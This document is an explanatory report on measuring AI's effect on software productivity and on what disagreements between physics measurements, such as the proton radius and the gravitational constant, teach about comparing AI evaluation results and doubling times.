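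METR (2026) also surveyed people, who estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been in March 2025, and twice as valuable in March 2026. A trial from the same period as the first estimate found a slowdown, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because the trial involved different people and value isn't the same as speed. Someone who takes just as long but produces a more useful result could truthfully report a gain. Still, the trial is a good reason to be cautious about self-reports, and METR's own staff, who knew about it, gave lower answers than any other group in the survey.

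### A company that doubled its pull requests

Records of ordinary work avoid the refusals, because nobody has to give up AI to take part. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose head of technology announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

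Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. Part of that rise could have come from other changes at the company, so He and colleagues compared each developer before and after starting to use AI, relative to co-workers in the same months. Their preferred estimate of the gain is a factor of 1.46, which combines a jump of about 12% when a developer starts using AI with a larger gain that builds up with use. Two other statistical methods, which compare each new user only with people who hadn't started yet, gave average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level.

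Those methods may underestimate AI's effect. If AI caused the company's rapid growth in early 2026, treating that growth as a general trend removes part of the effect. The raw doubling has the opposite problem, because it includes the effects of everything else that changed. The evidence therefore establishes the direction of the effect much better than its size.

The company's results conflict less with METR's first trial than they appear to. The company's gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. METR's developers worked on mature projects with early-2025 tools. Either or both of these factors could explain why they did worse, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of newer models from that of the growing use of AI. Randomly assigning current tools to tasks in old and new repositories would help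 to separate the effects of code age and newer tools.

He and his colleagues found little sign that the number of pull requests rose because developers were splitting up their work to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the number that added features rose along with the total. They note that none of their checks measures how much the extra code accomplishes.

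Merges at this company were also weaker evidence of quality in 2026 than in 2024, even though the company counted them the same way. In METR's study of maintainers, a merge meant that an expert had read the change and accepted it. At the company, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share checked by AI review bots rose from about 19% to 84%.

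The evidence from after merging is more reassuring. The company didn't reverse a larger share of merged changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain might not appear in either figure. Experienced reviewers could check whether the standard had slipped by assessing a random sample of merged changes from both years without knowing the dates.

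Human review has held up better in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no traces of AI, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

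### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

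| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A headline could report that AI made these developers 17 times as productive or 30% more productive, depending on which row it used. The rows are consistent because they count different things. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to bottlenecks. AI can write code quickly, but people still have to review it, fit it into the product and decide when it is ready to publish.

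Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, which means that neither can easily stand in for the other. For a single stage in which both count equally, this gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and no amount of extra code can raise it more than 26% above its starting level. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows how an enormous increase in code can produce a small increase in releases.

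Counting releases could understate the gain, since a developer might put twice as many features into each release, so the researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them. The data can't show which, but following the same apps for longer and asking reviewers to rate a random sample would help.

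Demirer and colleagues' figure for pull requests is 2.5 times, well above the 1.46 that He and colleagues prefer. The choice of comparison could explain part of the gap. With a control group from a year earlier, other changes for developers since then may inflate the estimate. Comparing colleagues in the same month can remove some of AI's own effect. The developers also differ, because one study covers public projects across GitHub and the other covers a single company. Running both analyses on the same developers would show how much the method matters.

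### How much research is eight times as much code?

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. But in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it put the acceleration from AI "well short of" a sustained doubling in the overall pace of the company's progress. METR's Thomas Kwa examined whether both statements could be true. The analysis is his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

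Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. Under those assumptions, a standard economic model implies that eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or 2.8. Overall progress also depends on computing power. If overall progress grows as researcher output to the power 0.55, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued, it is multiplied by only 1.8. The two statements from Anthropic would then describe different quantities and could both be right.

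The larger number might still be inflated. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, the real increase in code is 4.4 times, and a researcher's output has roughly doubled. Researchers may also be writing unimportant programs that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa considers both effects plausible, and his central estimate is a factor of about 2.5.

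Kwa's model requires coding and other research work to substitute for each other more easily than the stages in Demirer and colleagues' model do. He argues that an elasticity of substitution below 0.5 is implausible at Anthropic, because coding would have to be more than 23 times faster to produce eight times the code. The two models' elasticities needn't be equal, because they describe different production processes. Records of how researchers spend their time could test Kwa's elasticity. His model predicts that the share of time they spend coding has fallen from half to 17% if the elasticity is 0.5, and risen to 83% if it is 2.

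## What disagreeing measurements taught physics, and what carries over

When two AI evaluations give different answers, it is often hard to say whether the difference is larger than expected. Physicists routinely compare the spread of results with the uncertainties the laboratories stated, and call the results discordant if the spread is wider than those uncertainties would explain.

### The Birge ratio

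Suppose n laboratories report values x₁ to xₙ with standard uncertainties u₁ to uₙ. If a laboratory has judged its standard uncertainty correctly, its result has about a two in three chance of lying within that distance of the truth. The weighted mean x̄ gives each result a weight of 1/u², so precise results count for more. The Birge ratio, which the physicist Raymond Birge proposed in 1932, is

R = √( Σ((xᵢ − x̄)/uᵢ)² / (n − 1) )

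If the stated uncertainties are right, R should be near 1. With 16 independent results, it would exceed 1.3 only about one time in 20. With two results, it would exceed 2 about as often.

In 2010, physicists had two conflicting values for the radius of the proton. The weighted mean of the two values is 0.8422 femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres).

| Source | Radius | Stated uncertainty | Deviation from mean / uncertainty |
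|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended value, from experiments with electrons | 0.8768 | 0.0069 | 5.02 |
| New experiment with muons | 0.84184 | 0.00067 | −0.49 |

The squares of the values in the last column add up to 25.4 and n − 1 is 1, so R is about 5. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in two million tries. *The Proton Radius Puzzle* (Miller, 2026) uses a slightly different electron value, 0.8758 ± 0.0077, which gives an R of 4.4.

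The ratio can't show which laboratory is wrong. If every laboratory has understated its uncertainty by the same factor, R is the most probable value of that factor, according to *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* (2020). Multiplying both proton uncertainties by 5 gives a combined radius of 0.842 ± 0.003. But each laboratory may instead have overlooked an error of about the same absolute size. Merkatas and colleagues (2019) call this dark uncertainty in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*. Adding enough of it to both stated uncertainties to bring R down to 1 gives a combined radius of 0.859 ± 0.017, and the two measurements alone give no reason to prefer either correction.

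### The charge of the electron

Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops move in an electric field. He calculated the size of each drop from how fast it fell and the viscosity of air. The calculated charge is proportional to the viscosity to the power 1.5, so a viscosity 0.4% too low makes the charge 0.6% too low. In modern units, his 1917 value was 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, with an uncertainty of about 0.002 × 10⁻¹⁹.

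Around 1930, physicists used X-rays to measure the electron's charge another way. They measured an X-ray wavelength with a finely ruled grating, then used that wavelength to find the spacing of atoms in a crystal. They calculated the number of atoms in a mole from the spacing and the crystal's density. Electrolysis had already shown how much charge a mole of electrons carries. Dividing that charge by the number in a mole gave about 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs per electron, which was higher than Millikan's value by roughly six times his uncertainty.

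Earlier X-ray work could not have exposed the error, because physicists had calculated the crystal spacing from Millikan's value for the electron's charge. Measuring more oil drops wouldn't have helped either, since the calculation for every drop used the same value for the viscosity of air. New measurements in the 1930s showed that this value was too low, and correcting it brought the oil-drop result close to the X-ray result. This is the best way to resolve a conflict between measurements, because anyone could check the viscosity of air without knowing which charge the result would support.

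### The radius of the proton

A muon is a particle like an electron but about 200 times heavier. When it replaces the electron in a hydrogen atom, it orbits about 200 times closer to the proton, and Miller calculates that the proton's size shifts the atom's energy levels 8 million times more than in ordinary hydrogen. This made the muon measurement of the proton's size very precise. Its disagreement with the electron measurements was worrying because physicists expect muons and electrons to feel the same electric force, and some theorists proposed new particles to explain it.

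Later measurements on ordinary hydrogen mostly favoured the smaller radius:

| Year | Radius from ordinary hydrogen | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.8335 | 0.0095 |
| 2018 | 0.877 | 0.013 |
| 2019 | 0.833 | 0.010 |
| 2020 | 0.8482 | 0.0038 |
| 2022 | 0.8584 | 0.0051 |
| 2026 | 0.8406 | 0.0015 |
| 2026 | 0.8433 | 0.0031 |

The most precise of these measurements is in *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen* (Maisenbacher and colleagues, 2026). It agrees closely with the muon value of 0.8409 and differs by 5.5 standard deviations from the 2014 value from CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants. CODATA still wrote in its 2022 review that the puzzle was "not yet solved". Miller thinks the 2026 results have solved it, and that the radius is about 0.84.

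He is probably right about the radius, but the seven results still disagree. Their Birge ratio is 1.9, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand if the results were independent. Most of the excess scatter comes from the 2018 and 2022 values. The 2018 and 2020 experiments measured the same transition in hydrogen with different laser techniques, but *Precision spectroscopy of the 2S-nP transitions in atomic hydrogen* (2025) notes that one favoured the larger radius and the other the smaller.

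The older electron value combined 15 hydrogen measurements as if they were independent, although they relied on the same extremely precise measurement of one transition. This problem is also familiar from AI benchmarks. Miller concludes that the electron value's stated uncertainty was probably too small. The three measurements that avoided this dependence gave 0.868 ± 0.022, only 1.2 uncertainties from the muon value. The conflict would have looked much less dramatic in 2010 if physicists had allowed for the shared input.

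Researchers can also measure the proton's radius by scattering electrons off protons, but they have to choose a curve to fit to the data, and different curves have given both the large and the small radius from the same experiment. CODATA left scattering results out of its 2022 value partly for this reason.

### The gravitational constant

The gravitational constant, G, sets the strength of gravity. CODATA's value rests on 16 measurements with a Birge ratio of 3.6, meaning that they scatter about 3.6 times as much as their stated uncertainties predict. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) multiplies all the uncertainties by 3.9 rather than 3.6, because the committee wants every result to lie within two uncertainties of the mean, and the worst one was originally 7.7 uncertainties away.

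That worst result came from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris. The bureau's balance later moved to NIST, where Stephan Schlamminger spent ten years repeating the experiment. Four metal cylinders hang from a thin ribbon inside a ring of four heavier ones, whose gravity twists the ribbon. The team measured the twist and, separately, the voltage needed to prevent it.

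Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer his result towards the French one, so he asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to subtract a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses and seal the number in an envelope. Nobody on the team could calculate G until the envelope was opened. Schlamminger almost opened it in 2022, but held back when he realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He finally opened it at a conference in July 2024, and the result did not match the French one.

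NIST's April 2026 announcement gives G as 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, 0.0235% below the French value. The abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020, or 0.028% below. The abstract's figure and the French 6.67554 ± 0.00016 differ by 7.3 times their combined uncertainty (a Birge ratio of 7.3), even though both came from the same balance. The blinding was also limited, because the team analysed the experiment for almost two more years after opening the envelope.

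*Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026) found that the new result is very unlikely if every laboratory's stated uncertainty is right, but unremarkable if all the uncertainties, including NIST's, are about three times too small. NIST's four results, obtained with copper and sapphire masses and two methods for each, also scatter 2.9 times more than their uncertainties allow.

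Nobody has yet explained the scatter in measurements of G, but Kumar's preprint suggests a lead. The team measured a twisting force that was higher by a nearly constant amount when they let the balance turn than when they used a voltage to hold it still. If that offset is real, moving the heavy masses to change the gravitational pull should change its effect on G in a predictable way. An earlier check found that stray magnetic fields were an unlikely cause of the scatter.

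Physicists don't doubt that gravity has a definite strength just because their measurements of it disagree, since the recent results differ by only about 0.01%. The Birge ratio compares the disagreement between measurements with the uncertainties the laboratories reported. It can therefore be 3.6 for measurements that differ by 0.01%, and below 1 for AI time horizons that differ threefold but have wide uncertainties.

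### An agreement rule for the kilogram

Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Metrologists wanted to define it instead by fixing the Planck constant, h, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. They had two unrelated ways to measure h. One was the Kibble balance, which supports a weight with an electromagnetic force and compares mechanical with electrical power, using electrical standards that depend on h. The other was to count the atoms in an almost perfect silicon sphere, using the spacing between atoms in the crystal. This count gives Avogadro's number, which Perrin had measured with resin grains. Physicists already knew the product of the two constants far more precisely than either one, so they could calculate h from Avogadro's number.

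Around 2011 the best results from the two routes differed by about 18 parts in 100 million, nearly four times their combined uncertainty. The international committee for mass standards set these conditions for changing the definition:

1. At least three independent experiments, including both Kibble balances and silicon spheres, must give consistent values of h, each with a relative standard uncertainty of at most 5 parts in 100 million.

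2. At least one of them must have an uncertainty of at most 2 parts in 100 million.

3. Laboratories must have compared the mass standards used in the experiments with the old cylinder as directly as possible.

4. They must have tested the procedures for using the new definition.

The limits on uncertainty are the most useful part of this rule because, without them, the easiest way to meet it would be to run bad experiments.

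By 2017, measurements with better instruments met the conditions, though not perfectly. CODATA still had to multiply their uncertainties by 1.7 when it calculated the final value of h. Since the change, national laboratories have used a shared consensus value for the kilogram, because their separate experiments don't yet agree well enough for each laboratory to use its own value.

### Uncertainties that are too small

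The physics record shows that stated uncertainties deserve suspicion. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined measurements of physical constants and found that physicists had repeatedly been too confident. Birge, for example, recommended 299,796 ± 4 kilometres per second for the speed of light in 1929, then changed this to 299,776 ± 4 in 1941. The value is now fixed at 299,792.458, so his first recommendation was within its stated uncertainty, but his revision was off by about four times that amount.

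Newer measurements have the same problem. In 2017 the physicist David Bailey analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as common as a normal distribution predicts.

One problem is that people look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them. They tend to stop once it looks right, which leaves in place any errors that push it towards the expected value. When many laboratories do this, their results shift towards the value people already believe. Expectations can also determine where people look. The muon team first tuned its laser to the frequencies predicted by the larger proton radius, and saw no signal.

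This kind of drift makes the Birge ratio smaller. Several measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s agreed well with each other but were all too low, which misled Birge in 1941. A low ratio therefore can't show that results are right, and a ratio far below 1 is a reason to ask whether the laboratories knew each other's answers.

### The ratio for AI doubling times

Few published doubling times come with a confidence interval, but R can be roughly calculated for the closest match. AISI's doubling time for hacking is 4.7 months, and leaving out one model moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0. The jackknife, a standard method for turning such leave-one-out results into an uncertainty, gives at least about 0.6 months. METR's doubling time for software tasks is 4.2 months, a difference of 0.5. If it is equally uncertain, the combined uncertainty is 0.85 months and R is 0.5/0.85, or about 0.6.

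The two estimates are therefore consistent, but their uncertainties are so large that METR's figure could have been anywhere from 3.0 to 6.4 months without pushing R above 2. That interval covers almost the whole range of published doubling times for systems since 2024.

Other pairs of estimates seem to disagree more. For hacking since 2019, Peters found a doubling time of 5 months and Lyptus Research found 9.8. METR's first paper gave 212 days for software since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days, or a standard uncertainty of about 0.65 months. If both hacking estimates were that precise, R would be 5.2, about the same as for the proton in 2010. Each would need an uncertainty of at least 1.7 months to bring R down to 2.

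More likely, an interval of that size is too narrow for comparing studies. It comes from resampling, which can show how much the result depends on which tasks or models were drawn. Resampling wouldn't reveal that everyone who timed the tasks worked too slowly, or that a token limit held back the best systems.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Metrologists look for errors like these by having several laboratories measure the same object. For example, in *First international comparison of three different tabletop Kibble balances* (Konrad, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026), three different balances measured two sets of weights, from 1 milligram to 10 grams. Any differences between their results for the same weight must come from the balances or the way people used them.

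The nearest equivalent in AI is a series of joint tests by national AI safety institutes. The US, UK and Singapore institutes led the first test, which used Llama-3.1 405B, an open model, and focused on methods rather than results. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes this test as a proof of concept.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on the third exercise in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. In its cybersecurity part, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench (40 tasks) and InterCode (79). They started from common settings, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each then varied different settings, and other countries helped analyse the results.

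The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. Both models solved over half of InterCode but only around a tenth of Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, hurt only one model. Raising the token limit to 5 million hardly helped, even though one model had run out of tokens on 81% of its failed Cybench attempts.

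The exercise helps show which settings matter, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of balances. The three bodies varied different settings, so their results reveal little about whether separate laboratories get the same score from the same test. They also used the same software and the same version of Cybench, so a fault in either would have affected all three.

A language model scanned the transcripts of the InterCode runs and flagged failed attempts to reach the internet on almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, but on very few easy ones. Some of the hard tasks may have been hard only because the test environment lacked something they needed. Three laboratories could get the same low score on such tasks and all be wrong about the tested model's skill.

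### What evaluators can borrow

The most useful practice to borrow from physics would be a full error budget, which lists everything that could shift the result and estimates by how much. Time horizons vary multiplicatively, so the natural way to combine the entries is to square their logarithms, add the squares and take the square root. The entries below are invented, and each is a standard uncertainty.

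| Source of error | Could shift the horizon by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 1.5 |
| Human completion times | 1.4 |
| Token budget | 1.3 |
| Harness | 1.2 |
| All four combined | 1.85 |

Suppose two evaluators report horizons of 2 hours and 8 hours for one system. If each counts only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, R is 2.4 and the results look inconsistent. With the full uncertainty budget, R is 1.6, and two sound measurements would produce a value at least that large about one time in nine. Some entries in the budget can come from experiments. In another part of the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues compared two AI judges with human annotators on tests of fraud and information leaks. The judges disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

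Evaluators can also exchange test material, as laboratories exchange weights. If two institutes each ran both of their task suites on the same model, the four scores would help separate the causes of a disagreement. A difference between the suites that appeared at both institutes would point to the tasks, while a difference between the institutes on the same suite would point to the harness or the staff. The obstacle is that a private suite could leak from any institute that receives it. An institute could instead keep its tasks on site and invite the other's staff to bring their harness.

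NIST has begun to test models on data that developers can't see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. This kind of blinding keeps test questions out of training, but it doesn't stop evaluators from steering a result towards the trend they expect. To prevent that, they could copy the sealed envelope by having a colleague replace the models' names with codes and stretch the gaps between their release dates by a secret factor. The measured doubling time would increase by the same factor, and the analysts would decide which models and tasks to exclude before learning the true figure.

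Evaluators could also adapt the kilogram committee's rule by stating before testing how many independent suites must agree, how closely, and how large an uncertainty disqualifies a result. An institute that expected its measurement to matter would then have a reason to make it more precise instead of reporting an interval wide enough to overlap with everyone else's.

### Where the comparison with physics fails

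Electrons had the same charge in Millikan's experiment as in the X-ray experiments, but AI systems change, sometimes without a change of name. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. An evaluator who disagreed with AISI about "Mythos Preview" might have tested a different version. Open models avoid this problem because anyone can keep an exact copy, but the strongest commercial models are often available only through their developers.

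An error budget also goes out of date. The two open models in the joint exercise gained almost nothing from extra tokens, while AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from them. An evaluator who measured the effect on last year's models would badly underestimate it for this year's. Physicists could keep measuring hydrogen throughout the 16 years they worked on the proton, but a developer may withdraw an AI system before evaluators resolve a disagreement about it.

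The main difference is that physicists could predict what one measurement implied for another. Electrolysis and the atomic spacing of a crystal together fixed the charge that the oil drops should have given, so a gap of 0.6% meant that someone had made a mistake. There is no comparable way to calculate what a system's hacking horizon should be when its software horizon is 12 hours. If two suites disagree, one may be wrong or the system may be better at one kind of work, and a Birge ratio of 5 could arise in either case.
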